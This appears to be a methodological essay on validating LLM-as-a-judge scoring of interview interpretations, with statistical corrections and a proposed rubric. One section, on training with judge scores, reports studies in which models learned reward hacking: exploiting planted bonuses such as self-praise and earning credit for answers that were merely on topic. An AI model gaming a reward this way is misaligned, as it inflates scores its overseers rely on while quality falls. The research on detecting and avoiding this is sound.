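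Each crowdworker's scores correlated at .61 to .63 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. The experts' average predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did, which suggests the problem wasn't that the judge was too weak a model to predict them. Increasing the judge's size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters raised its correlation with the experts from .13 to .55, but its correlation with the crowd stayed near zero.

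The panels seem to have measured different things. Differences between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The crowd's scores depended more on the article being summarized. They would therefore be almost useless for comparing systems, even though their average had a reliability of about .82 to .83. High reliability shows that raters are consistent, but it doesn't show that they are judging what the researcher wants to know. The same limit applies to the reliability figures in the teacher-interview study.

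The title slightly overstates the result, because the larger judges clearly agreed better with the experts. Narayanan's text more carefully describes agreement as a joint property of the judge and the panel. The cause of the split is unknown. Both panels had the same instructions, but the experts scored in two rounds and could see one another's first scores in the second. Their agreement, on a chance-corrected measure called Krippendorff's α, rose from .41 to .71 between the rounds. In the first round, they had agreed less than the crowdworkers, whose α was .49. Discussion can raise α by correcting oversights or by leading people to adopt a colleague's reading of a remark.

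### Approving what sounds plausible

People can also approve an inference because it is likely to be true in general, without checking whether the source supports it. The headphones example is the closest these studies come to direct evidence of this. The woman wearing headphones is probably listening to music, but she could be listening to a podcast, talking on the phone or keeping her ears warm. Three of the first five raters still accepted the inference that she was listening to music.

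These examples show that a small panel can accept a guess that is merely plausible, but they don't establish that people generally tend to do so. If 7% of people accept an inference, at least three out of five raters will accept it about 0.3% of the time, so a dataset with thousands of pairs will contain some of these flukes. Nie and colleagues also screened and trained their raters and told them to accept only statements that were "definitely correct", so some of the 93 who chose "neutral" may have been applying a stricter standard rather than reading more carefully. In the pistols example, by contrast, most of the small panel rejected an inference that 94 out of 100 raters later accepted.

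Raters of interview interpretations may still accept one because it sounds plausible, without checking the transcript. Han and colleagues' raters could consult the transcript, but the study doesn't report how often they did. Unreliable software is often frustrating, so "The system's unreliability was a source of frustration" can sound right to someone who hasn't read excerpt 86. The rubric also instructed raters to value implied intentions, which gave them a reason to favor such an interpretation and no particular reason to doubt it.

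A researcher could test for this by attaching some interpretations to the wrong excerpts. If raters give "frustration" a 4 beside an unrelated remark about the same software, their 4.22 for excerpt 86 is weak evidence of what that speaker meant. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues ran a similar check on language models, and human raters should be tested the same way.

### When the human score can serve as the reference

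Items on which people agree are the most informative about a judge. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, sorted inference pairs by how many of five human raters had chosen the same label. They then counted how often the most frequent label from Claude 3 Sonnet matched the human majority:

| Agreement among the five people | Judge matched them, MNLI | Judge matched them, SNLI |
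|---|---|---|
| All five | 89% | 80% |
| Four of five | 78% | 76% |
| Three or fewer | 61% | 61% |

Over all the MNLI pairs, the judge's α with the human majority was .72, slightly higher than the .70 among the people themselves. But the judge contradicted all five people on 11% of the unanimous MNLI pairs and 20% of the unanimous SNLI pairs, so its higher α doesn't show that it was as good as a human rater. The contested pairs hid these disagreements by lowering the human α. Unanimity among five raters isn't conclusive either, because all five will accept an interpretation about a third of the time if 80% of readers would accept it.

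By this measure, excerpt 693 is a fair test of the judge because almost all the raters agreed. Excerpt 86 is a doubtful test because its interpretation is plausible enough that raters who haven't checked the context would approve it.

Human scores are a good reference for how competent readers would understand a remark if the raters resemble those readers, have the same context and criterion as the judge, and broadly agree. When the raters disagree, the distribution of their ratings is a better reference than the average. If the researcher wants to know only what the transcript states, even unanimous approval under a rubric that rewards implied meaning is the wrong reference. If the question is what a particular teacher meant, the researcher can sometimes ask the teacher, though the teacher may not remember what they meant by an unfinished sentence several months earlier.

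## How the two errors change scores and rankings

Suppose human raters broadly agree on how good a set of interpretations is. An LLM judge scores the same set, taking points off for licensed inferences and adding points for surface alignment. A simple model of its score is

J = H − p·x + r·y

Here H is the human score, x is the share of the interpretation that is licensed inference, and y is the interpretation's surface alignment, from 0 to 1. The penalty p is the amount the judge would subtract if the interpretation were entirely licensed inference, and the reward r is the amount it would add if surface alignment were complete.

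### When the order flips

In this invented example, p is 2 and r is 1.5:

| System | H | x | y | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.0 − 0.2 + 1.2 = 4.0 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4.0 − 1.2 + 0.3 = 3.1 |

People score B 1.0 point higher than A, but the judge scores A 0.9 points higher than B. Neither error alone would have reversed the order. With only the penalty, the systems would tie at 2.8, and with only the reward, B would still lead 4.3 to 4.2.

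In general, if people think B is better, the judge puts A ahead when

p(x_B − x_A) + r(y_A − y_B) > H_B − H_A

In the example, the left side is 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the right side is 1.0. Only differences between the systems affect their ranking. If both draw the same amount of inference and have the same surface alignment, their order stays the same however large p and r are. General leniency, like the 0.91 points in the teacher-interview study, also doesn't change the order.

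Rankings flip easily when two models are close in quality. In that study, GPT-5.1 was 0.11 points ahead of Qwen in the human composite and 0.12 behind in the judge's, a swing of 0.23. With a penalty of 2, GPT-5.1's interpretations would need to contain only about 12 percentage points more licensed inference than Qwen's to produce that swing. The human gap was well within the noise, so the example only shows how small a difference in licensed inference could reverse the ranking. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a finding from text ranking that disagreements concentrate on pairs of similar quality.

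*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general model, in which the judge's underlying score is β times the human score plus a weighted sum of features such as length or sentiment. The formula above is roughly the case with β = 1 and two features. If β is below 1, the judge also compresses real differences in quality, so smaller errors are enough to flip the order. The method estimates the weights from human labels and tests whether each differs from zero. Han and colleagues didn't measure x and y, which the method would require, so p and r are unknown for their judge.

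The penalty p is also relative to the human raters. If their rubric gives extra credit for implied meaning and the judge gives none, p will be positive even though the judge doesn't lower scores for inference.

### More items, the same error

Scoring more items reduces random noise but does not change p or r. Suppose the difference between A's and B's scores on a single item has a standard deviation of 2 points. With ten items, noise would put B ahead about 8% of the time. With a hundred, B would almost never be ahead, so the larger test would produce the wrong ranking more often.

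Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, judges tended to disagree with the human vote on the same comparisons, and a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge.

A ranking can also look stable when the judgments behind it are messy. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examines Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark on which an LLM judge compares models' answers to 500 difficult questions. Four judges gave each comparison an overall verdict and scores on five criteria, such as correctness and style. Depending on the judge, the five scores left between 26% and about 90% of the variation in the overall verdicts unexplained. Converting the same verdicts to Elo ratings still produced an almost perfectly smooth ranking. Some of the unexplained variation may be harmless, since the rubric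 asked judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject. But a smooth ranking is not evidence that the judges followed the rubric.

Opposite errors can cancel in an average. In the model, this happens when p times the average x equals r times the average y. Suppose a system writes seven interpretations. Three consist entirely of licensed inference and deserve a 5 each, but the judge gives them a 3. The other four only repeat the topic and deserve a 2 each, but the judge gives them a 3.5. The deserved scores and the judge's scores both add up to 23, so their averages match. But every score is off by at least 1.5 points, and the judge scores the four weak interpretations higher than the three good ones.

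The four cases that Han and colleagues printed come close to this. The human composites average 3.44 and the judge's scores average 3.50, although the two typically differ by 2.6 points on a single case. The averages are close partly by chance, because they depend on which cases Han and colleagues chose to print.

In Valjakka and colleagues' test of hallucination labels, the judge, Claude Opus 4.7, mislabeled 112 of the 900 answers when given the factual prompt. These errors were split almost evenly between false positives and misses, so the judge flagged nearly as many answers as the main annotator did (397 versus 401).

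Checking agreement item by item is therefore a stricter test than comparing averages or measuring correlation. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 LLM judges with human experts who graded the accuracy of answers. The scores of 36 judges correlated with the experts' average at .80 or higher, but only 27 of those 36 agreed with individual experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

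### Yes/no labels

Many judges return a pass or a fail instead of a score. A judge that penalizes licensed inference then fails some interpretations it should pass, and a judge that rewards surface alignment passes some it should fail. Let θ be the true share of failures. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real failures the judge catches, and specificity (Sp) is the share of acceptable interpretations it passes. On average, the share of failures it reports is

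q = Se·θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

The first term is the real failures it catches and the second is its false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a judge that recognizes 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, so Sp is 0.9 and Se is 0.7:

| True failure rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
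| 10% | 7% | 9% | 16% |
| 25% | 17.5% | 7.5% | 25% |
| 40% | 28% | 6% | 34% |

This judge makes good systems look worse than they are and bad systems look better. Two systems with true rates of 10% and 40% appear 18 points apart instead of 30. The judge's errors cancel only when the true rate is 25%. In a simulation with 1,000 items per test, the usual 95% confidence interval around the reported rate almost never contained the true rate unless the true rate was close to 25%.

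### Does following the letter give a lower bound?

According to one argument, a judge that applies its guidelines literally can only undercount failures. A judge instructed to look for false claims about the teacher will pass an interpretation that makes no claims about the teacher, even if it notices that the interpretation is useless. The reported failure rate would then be a lower bound on the true one.

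The reported failure rate is guaranteed not to exceed the true rate only if the judge never raises a false alarm. With Sp = 1, the formula reduces to q = Se·θ, which can't exceed θ. With any lower specificity, the reported rate can be too high, as in the table, where a true rate of 10% becomes 16%. For a particular set of items, the reported rate is too low exactly when missed failures outnumber false alarms.

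Applying a rule literally can produce either kind of error. A rule that doesn't address empty interpretations lets them through, while a rule that counts only explicit content as support also rejects good ones. Under Valjakka and colleagues' strict faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4's judgments gave a hallucination rate of 86%, while the main annotator, who was labelling factual correctness, found 45%. Treating 86% as a lower bound on factual errors would therefore have been badly wrong.

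Other data fit the argument better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares five candidate judges with a panel of three stronger models on whether answers met the criteria in a rubric. Every judge made errors in both directions but passed too many criteria overall. On medical questions, the failure rates they reported were too low by between half a point (GPT-OSS-20B) and 36 points (Qwen3-30B-A3B). The researchers could tell only because they had the panel's labels, and someone with trustworthy labels can estimate the true rate and doesn't need a bound.

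The matching claim, that a judge guided by the spirit of its instructions gives an upper bound, holds only if the judge catches every failure. A judge that reads generously may well miss some by accepting plausible guesses as sound inferences.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

Solving the formula for the true rate gives

θ = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

If the judge in the table reports 34%, the corrected rate is (0.34 − 0.1)/0.6, or 40%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. To use it, a researcher has people label a sample of items, compares their labels with the judge's to estimate Se and Sp, and applies the formula to the judge's rate across all the items it scored.

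With 200 human labels, Lee and colleagues' corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as intended. The intervals are wide because they include the uncertainty in Se and Sp. In one setting, an interval narrower than ten percentage points required about 200 human labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

People could instead label a random sample and report the result without a judge. Lee and colleagues' formulas imply that a judge that recognizes passes and failures equally well must be right more than about 85% of the time before its corrected estimate can be more precise than the one from human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

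A newer method, prediction-powered inference, also works for ratings. It takes the judge's average score over all items and adds the average human score minus the average judge score on the labelled sample. If the judge averages 4.5 over 700 interpretations, and people rate a random 60 of them 0.9 points lower on average than the judge does, the estimated human average is 3.6.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) illustrates the method with an invented student who wants to know whether a "plain writing" instruction improves a model's answers. The judge scores 60 answers with the instruction and 60 without it, and the difference is −0.08 points out of 25, effectively a tie. But this judge favors long answers, and the instruction makes answers shorter. The student labels 15 random answers from each group without knowing which group they came from, and the correction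 uses those labels to estimate the judge's error.

The judge can be as biased as before, as long as the labels are good and the sample is random. The 60 rated outputs in the teacher-interview study wouldn't qualify as a random sample, because they were chosen to cover different speakers, lengths and sentence fragments.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared the two approaches for yes/no labels and found that PPI++, a tuned version of prediction-powered inference, is more precise. Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because it still works when the share of failures differs between the labelled sample and the full set. A researcher could then reuse old labels, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same.

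### When the error rates differ between systems

The two errors make that unlikely, because they depend on how a system writes. A system that draws many inferences triggers more false alarms, and one that only repeats the topic gets more undeserved passes. In another invented example, the judge catches 60% of A's failures and passes 90% of its acceptable interpretations. For B, which infers more, the figures are 80% and 70%. The researcher labels 100 interpretations from each system and either pools them to estimate one pair of error rates or keeps them separate:

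| System | True failure rate | Judge's report | Corrected with pooled rates | Corrected with separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 25% | 9% | 30% |
| B | 20% | 40% | 41% | 20% |

The pooled correction makes the comparison worse because it makes the gap between two systems look bigger and can't fix a wrong order. With shared error rates, the corrected gap is the reported gap divided by Se + Sp − 1, which is between 0 and 1 for any imperfect judge that does better than chance.

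This happened with real data in Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On the biology questions of a benchmark called MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were as follows:

| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 4.8 | |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
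| Shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Correcting the scores with separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the resulting interval was too wide to use. PPI++ got the direction of the difference between the models right but overstated the lead threefold.

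Fiedler recommends reporting Se + Sp − 1 for each system and the difference between them. A large difference is a good reason to distrust a shared correction, but a shared correction can still mislead when the difference is small. On the math questions, where the difference could have been zero, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind although the two models were practically tied.

Good overall accuracy doesn't rule out the problem either. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked models about invented films, cities and scientists and compared how often different follow-up prompts led them to make things up. The automatic scorer had an F1 score of .916, where 1 is perfect, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompts. With 48 answers per prompt, chance could explain that spread. On 300 matched cases, though, the difference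 between two prompts was 9.3 points using the scorer and 2.3 using the reference rater. The reference rater was another LLM, so the true difference is unknown.

Crayton also tried correcting a different comparison with separate error rates and got 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, so 48 labels per prompt were far too few. Crayton recommends labeling matched cases from both sides of the comparison. For interviews, people would score both systems' interpretations of the same excerpts, but in the teacher-interview study, each rated excerpt came with only one model's interpretation.

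*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise recommends calibrating each pair of model and judge. It found that judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, because a judge can't credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong. A judge that misses what a teacher implied would also fail to credit a model that caught it.

### Training on the judge's scores

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training therefore reinforces anything that raises J, whether or not it raises H. In the example with p = 2 and r = 1.5, a model that started like system B could raise its score from 3.1 to 4.0 by becoming like system A, but its quality would fall by one point.

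Models can learn to exploit rewards for surface features during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) showed this directly in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a judge's score plus a bonus for a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight set-ups, the score with the bonus kept climbing while the score without it stalled or fell. The other two did not show this pattern, possibly because the model never discovered the feature. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

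In six training runs, models learned a rewarded feature sooner when that feature already tended to appear in successful answers. The sample is small, but it suggests that models would easily learn surface alignment if it were rewarded, since good interpretations are usually on topic too.

Mahmoud and colleagues observed a similar problem without planting a bias. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. GPT-4o-mini's scores rose sharply, while those from a panel of stronger models improved much less and then levelled off. Of the medical criteria for which the model had newly gained credit, the whole panel rejected 39% at the start of training and 65% by the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

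The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from all their main runs by type of error. In 21%, the judge accepted an answer because it was on the right broad topic. In another 18%, the judge inferred a required claim that the answer never stated. So these judges often inferred too much, which is the opposite of the error in excerpt 693. However, the analysis covered only undeserved credit, so it couldn't have detected cases where a judge wrongly refused credit for a sound inference.

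Evidence on the inference penalty is less direct. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, rewarded a model only for the share of its claims that web searches supported, it learned to give much shorter and less detailed answers. When the reward also counted the number of supported facts, a model could raise its score by adding correct facts that didn't address the question. For example, when asked who Leon Wildes is, one model replied that he is an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law.

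*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewarded each sentence of a model's reasoning that a detector classified as faithful to the source and penalized the others. The model began producing steps that were correct but added no information. In summarization, *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that a system can become more faithful just by copying more of its source. The methods it tested didn't consistently beat a control that copied as much.

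None of these experiments trained a model on a judge that marks down licensed inferences about what a speaker meant, so the claim that such training would stop a model from making them is a prediction. It is plausible because, if the judge treats a licensed inference like an invention, the model gets a higher reward for leaving out either one. Adding a reward for surface alignment should push the model towards sentences like "The interviewee discusses professional development".

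Chen and colleagues addressed a similar problem by rewarding accuracy, detail and relevance together, which cut the hallucination rate by 23 percentage points and increased the number of supported facts by 23% without making answers less helpful. For interviews, though, a reward for supported facts would still favor interpretations padded with things the teacher said outright. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) addresses another similar problem by removing a random subset of the criteria at each training step, which raised the scores a stronger judge gave by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. This probably wouldn't help much with a literal judge, which would read the remaining criteria just as literally.

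## Writing a rubric that says how much inference is allowed

Bedrock's Faithfulness prompt doesn't specify whether a sound inference counts as support. The human raters in the teacher-interview study used a rubric that rewarded implied meaning but didn't define when an inference goes too far. A one-page rubric can settle both points. Researchers have tested some of the steps for writing one, mostly on other kinds of text, and the rest are reasoned proposals.

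| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Decide what the score is for | Proposal |
| Define levels of support and say which are acceptable | Similar labels tested on short invented texts |
| Score support and depth separately | Separate scoring tested with other criteria |
| Require a quotation and a reason | Quotations tested on essays and summaries, reasons untested |
| Supply the speaker, context and task | Proposal |
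| Include example interpretations | Tested as training for human raters |
| Give people and the judge the same criterion and text | Matching criteria tested on factual answers |
| Fix the wording and run a pilot | Effects of rewording tested, this pilot a proposal |

Writing a rubric starts with its purpose, which determines which mistakes matter. A team checking quotations should reject any inference, while a team studying what teachers think needs to allow inferences but limit them. Words like "reasonable" or "appropriate" won't set that limit. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an OpenAI rubric for political bias that relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which different political traditions understand differently. A judge applying such a rubric has to pick one meaning, and its score doesn't show which one.

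### A model rubric

This version is for researchers who want to know what a speaker meant and will read each interpretation beside the transcript.

1. Split the interpretation into claims. Treat every cause, attitude and named speaker as a separate claim.
2. Compare each claim with the transcript, not with the claim before it, and give it the first label that fits:

| Label | When to use it | Acceptable? |
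|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell | Missing text would decide whether the claim is acceptable | Withhold the verdict |
| Contradicted | The transcript states or clearly implies the opposite | No |
| Stated | The speaker says it or takes it for granted, in any words | Yes |
| Entailed | It must be true if what the speaker said is true | Yes |
| Licensed inference | It could be false, but particular words or context favor it over the obvious alternatives | Yes |
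| Speculation | It could be true, but nothing favors it over the alternatives | No |

3. For each licensed inference, quote the words it rests on, explain in one sentence how they lead to the claim, and name the likeliest alternative.
4. Set aside the unacceptable claims and rate the depth of the rest. Give 0 if they only name the topic, 1 if they convey part of what the speaker meant, and 2 if they convey the main point. If the speaker meant no more than the words say, an accurate restatement gets a 2.
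5. Fail any interpretation that contains a contradicted claim or speculation. Rank the others by depth.

The rubric should come with examples. For the teacher who said, "We used the app for two weeks. It marked half their right answers wrong. We're back on paper," they could be:

| Interpretation | Support | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher gave up on the app because it marked right answers wrong. | Stated, with a licensed cause | 2 |
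| The teacher opposes the school's plan to buy more software. | Speculation | Fails |
| The teacher talks about using an app. | Stated | 0 |

The last sentence of step 4 is meant to discourage overreach. Without it, a model could get full marks for interpreting "The meeting is at four" only by finding a hidden meaning.

"Takes it for granted" covers presuppositions in questions. If an interviewer asks a teacher "Why did you stop using the app?", the transcript supports the claim that the interviewer believes the teacher used it. The teacher may reply "I never did", so raters have to keep track of whose belief a claim reports.

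### Can raters tell the levels apart?

*Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test. It splits the usual "entailed" label into "explicit" and "implied", and keeps "neutral" and "contradiction". In one item, a colleague asks Alicia whether she wants to hang out later, and she answers, "I could do with a stiff drink." The claim that Alicia hopes to spend time with the colleague is labeled implied, and the claim that she would benefit from a night out is labeled neutral.

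The six authors labeled 16 practice items, discussed their answers, and then labeled 200 more, with three people labeling each one. Their agreement was good (a kappa of .71), and the majority label matched the dataset's 93.5% of the time. But they invented the categories themselves, so other raters would probably agree less. The line between implied and neutral is also debatable in places. For example, someone who says she could do with a stiff drink is arguably implying something about a night out.

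Language models from 2024 did worse on the implied items. With eight examples in the prompt, six of these models labeled between 61% and 74% of those items correctly. A smaller model that Havaldar and colleagues trained on the dataset got 88.5%. Newer models would presumably do better without training on it.

Their "implied" label also covers both logical deductions and conversational implicatures, which the model rubric separates as "entailed" and "licensed inference". Both are acceptable here, so confusing them doesn't affect the score. The important boundary is between licensed inference and speculation, and the test for it in step 2 is a proposal. In their study of dialogue summaries, Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton gave circumstantial inferences their own label, but their definition doesn't separate strong inferences from weak ones.

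Asking for the labels in a fixed order may help. Ding and colleagues had annotators record intermediate decisions, such as whether the document supported the sentence, as well as the final label. Their software rejected any label that didn't match those decisions. It would be easy to add the same check for a judge, for example by rejecting "licensed inference" when the judge hasn't quoted anything.

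### Two scores and a rule for combining them

Scoring support and depth separately distinguishes an unsupported interpretation from a shallow one, which a single score can't do. But the two scores may favor different interpretations. Suppose interpretation A is fully supported but shallow, while B is deep but partly invented. If each criterion is scored 0 or 1, with weight w on support and 1 − w on depth, A's total is w and B's is 1 − w. A scores higher if w is above 0.5 and B does if it is below, so a rubric that doesn't state the weights doesn't determine which interpretation is better.

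LLM judges tend to pick a winner even when the rubric doesn't determine one. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave six open models exact scores on five criteria and told them to name a winner only if one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The rule banned weights and majority votes. All six models got every clear case right, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, where each response was better on some criterion. Whenever a model kept its choice after the two responses were swapped, it had chosen the response that won on more criteria, as the banned majority vote would.

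Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But when judges had to work from the responses themselves, even a strong reasoning model, GPT-6.1-sol, named a winner in 16 of 45 conflicts on which four human raters agreed. It is safer to have the judge score each criterion and let ordinary software apply step 5. The software will do this correctly, though it can't fix a wrong score.

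The judge should also score support and depth in separate calls. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared models' verdicts when they saw one criterion at a time with their verdicts when they saw the whole list. On medical conversations with up to ten criteria each, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 89% of the criteria, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of the conversations. Even with three criteria, all three scores matched in only 41% of cases. Random variation can't explain this, because the models almost always repeated their verdicts when the list stayed the same.

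Feuer and colleagues found a related problem in judges that scored five criteria at once. Scores on most pairs of criteria correlated above .93, so the judges hardly distinguished correctness from style. Scoring the criteria one at a time changed the raw scores considerably but left the ranking of models much the same. Both studies show that when criteria are scored together, the scores depend on which other criteria are included, but neither shows that separate scores are closer to human ones.

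*GIM* (2026), a benchmark that spans several cognitive domains, follows the common principle that no rubric item's score should depend on another's. Step 4 breaks this principle by counting only acceptable claims toward depth, so that a model can't earn depth credit by inventing an interesting motive. A team can still use separate calls by running the support check first and sending only the claims that pass to the depth check.

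### Quoting the evidence

Step 3 makes a judge's verdict easier to check, because software can confirm that a quotation occurs in the transcript. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) builds a scoring system around this idea. A language model turns a human rubric into a checklist once, and the system reuses that checklist unchanged for every text. The judge must cite evidence for its answers, and a final stage uses 200 human-scored examples to adjust the results to the human scale.

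They measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The table shows what happened with GPT-4o-mini as the judge when they removed one part at a time:

| Version | Argumentative essays | Summaries | Essays by learners of English | Descriptions of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | .71 | .40 | .53 | .61 |
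| Without a fixed checklist | .68 | .34 | .51 | .55 |
| Without cited evidence | .68 | .37 | .51 | .56 |
| Without the final scale adjustment | .66 | .34 | .49 | .50 |

Removing the evidence requirement lowered agreement on all four tasks, but by only .02 to .05, which is within the margin of error on each. The requirement is a reasonable way to make scores checkable, but there is little evidence that it makes them more accurate.

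A judge can also draw a bad inference from an accurate quotation, for example by quoting "Some of the students passed" and concluding that the exam was badly designed. Hong and colleagues list criteria that depend on implicit properties of a text as a subject for future work. The model rubric therefore also asks for the judge's reasoning and the most likely alternative, so that a person can see where the inference goes wrong. Whether this improves the judge's verdicts is untested.

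The judge needs enough text to find the evidence. For each excerpt, a team should supply the speaker's name or role, the surrounding turns and the task the model was given, and should show human raters the same material. The transcript should also keep hesitations and other sounds. Han and colleagues removed speech fillers from their interviews before giving them to the models. This is normal practice and often harmless, but a long "um" before "it was fine" may be the only sign that the speaker doesn't mean it.

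### The four excerpts under the model rubric

The model rubric gives a firm answer for only one of the four cases that Han and colleagues printed, because the published texts omit words that could change the answers for the other three.

| Excerpt | Main claim | Support | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 693 | The interviewer is astonished | Licensed inference | 2 |
| 86 | An unreliable system frustrated the speaker | Cannot tell | Not rated |
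| 153 | The speaker describes extensive experience as an educator | Cannot tell (speculation if the line is complete) | Not rated |
| 710 | The interviewee discusses professional development | Topic stated, speaker unclear | 0 |

In excerpt 693, the part of the interpretation about astonishment passes. The evidence is the interviewer's "oh my god, that's a lot", which shows a strong reaction to an amount. The most likely alternative is that the interviewer was only being polite, but "oh my god" is stronger than politeness requires. The printed interpretation stops at "astonished by how much", so the missing words could still contain an error, such as the wrong amount.

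Excerpt 86 contains three claims: that "it" was a system, that the system was unreliable, and that the speaker found this frustrating. If the transcript showed that the speaker had asked a program the same question twice and received opposite answers, the first two claims would be acceptable. The claim of frustration would still need its own evidence, because people also find inconsistent software funny, or expect it. If the transcript contained no sign of annoyance, the interpretation would fail, even though the human raters gave it 4.22 out of 5. The model rubric may therefore be stricter than the raters were.

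Nothing in "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" suggests that the teacher has extensive experience rather than being in their first year. The claim in excerpt 153 is speculation unless the missing words or the surrounding turns contain more information about the teacher's career.

The verdict on excerpt 710 depends on the speaker label for "So we're talking about a PD that". The interpretation passes with a depth of 0 if the interviewee said it and fails if the interviewer did. Either way, it can't get full marks unless the part that Han and colleagues cut goes further than the part they printed.

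### Changes for a medical record

Suppose a patient tells a nurse, "I've been skipping the evening tablets. They make me dizzy." A model writing up the conversation might make these claims:

| Claim | Label | Interview research | Medical record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient reports skipping the evening tablets. | Stated | Accept | Accept |
| The dizziness is the reason for skipping them. | Licensed inference | Accept | Only as a question to confirm |
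| The patient has low blood pressure. | Speculation | Reject | Reject |

The labels stay the same and only the list of acceptable ones changes. The inference about the dizziness is very likely right, but a doctor who reads it as a fact may change the prescription without asking about other reasons, such as the cost of the tablets. Putting the inference in a separate field for questions keeps it useful without presenting it as something the patient said.

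The wording "the patient reports" also matters more here. A patient's statement establishes only that they said it, so the record shouldn't present what they said as a finding. A researcher studying teachers' opinions can be less strict about such wording, since the opinion is usually what they want to know.

For a record, the second score should check for a list of required content, such as medicines, allergies and reported side effects, instead of measuring depth. A note that leaves out the dizziness is dangerous even if the rest of it is faithful. Any team making these changes should test them on medical conversations, because Havaldar and colleagues warn that their data, which come from everyday situations, may not carry over to medical or legal text.

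### When detailed instructions help

An early result suggested that detailed rubrics make little difference. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) compared prompts that only named a criterion with prompts that also defined it and described each score. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human scores was .468 with the name alone and .469 with the full rubric. Llama 3 8B improved from .29 to .35, while Phi-3 got worse.

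But most of the criteria were familiar, such as fluency and coherence, and a model can apply these reasonably well from the name. The details made more difference on some less obvious criteria. One dataset of stories had a rubric for "logicality", defined as how far the story obeys common sense, and its average correlations rose from .27 to .34. On ordinary news summaries, they rose only from .37 to .38.

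The much larger improvement in Valjakka and colleagues' hallucination test fits this explanation. In their second prompt, they told judges to apply a different standard, while Murugadoss and colleagues mostly spelled out one that the models already shared with people. A judge can't tell from the word "faithfulness" whether a licensed inference counts as support, so a sentence explaining this should help more than a long description of coherence.

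A judge can also have a clear rubric and mostly ignore it. Feuer and colleagues found that some judges did this when giving overall verdicts. Reasoning before answering helped DeepSeek-R1-32B only somewhat, reducing the share of variation in its overall verdicts that its own scores didn't explain from almost 90% to 71%. This is another reason to calculate the final result from the separate scores instead of asking the judge for an overall verdict.

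Breaking a rubric into yes/no questions has had mixed results. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that the best way to create a checklist varied with the judge and the task, and that many items didn't improve agreement with people. Some of these items closely resembled ones that people had written, so a question can look sensible and still not help. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a toolkit for generating checklists, also notes that they aren't consistently useful and need clearly defined, objective criteria. On the presupposition checklist that Azin and colleagues used, the judge agreed with the two linguistics students on 79% of the answers, ten percentage points less often than the students agreed with each other.

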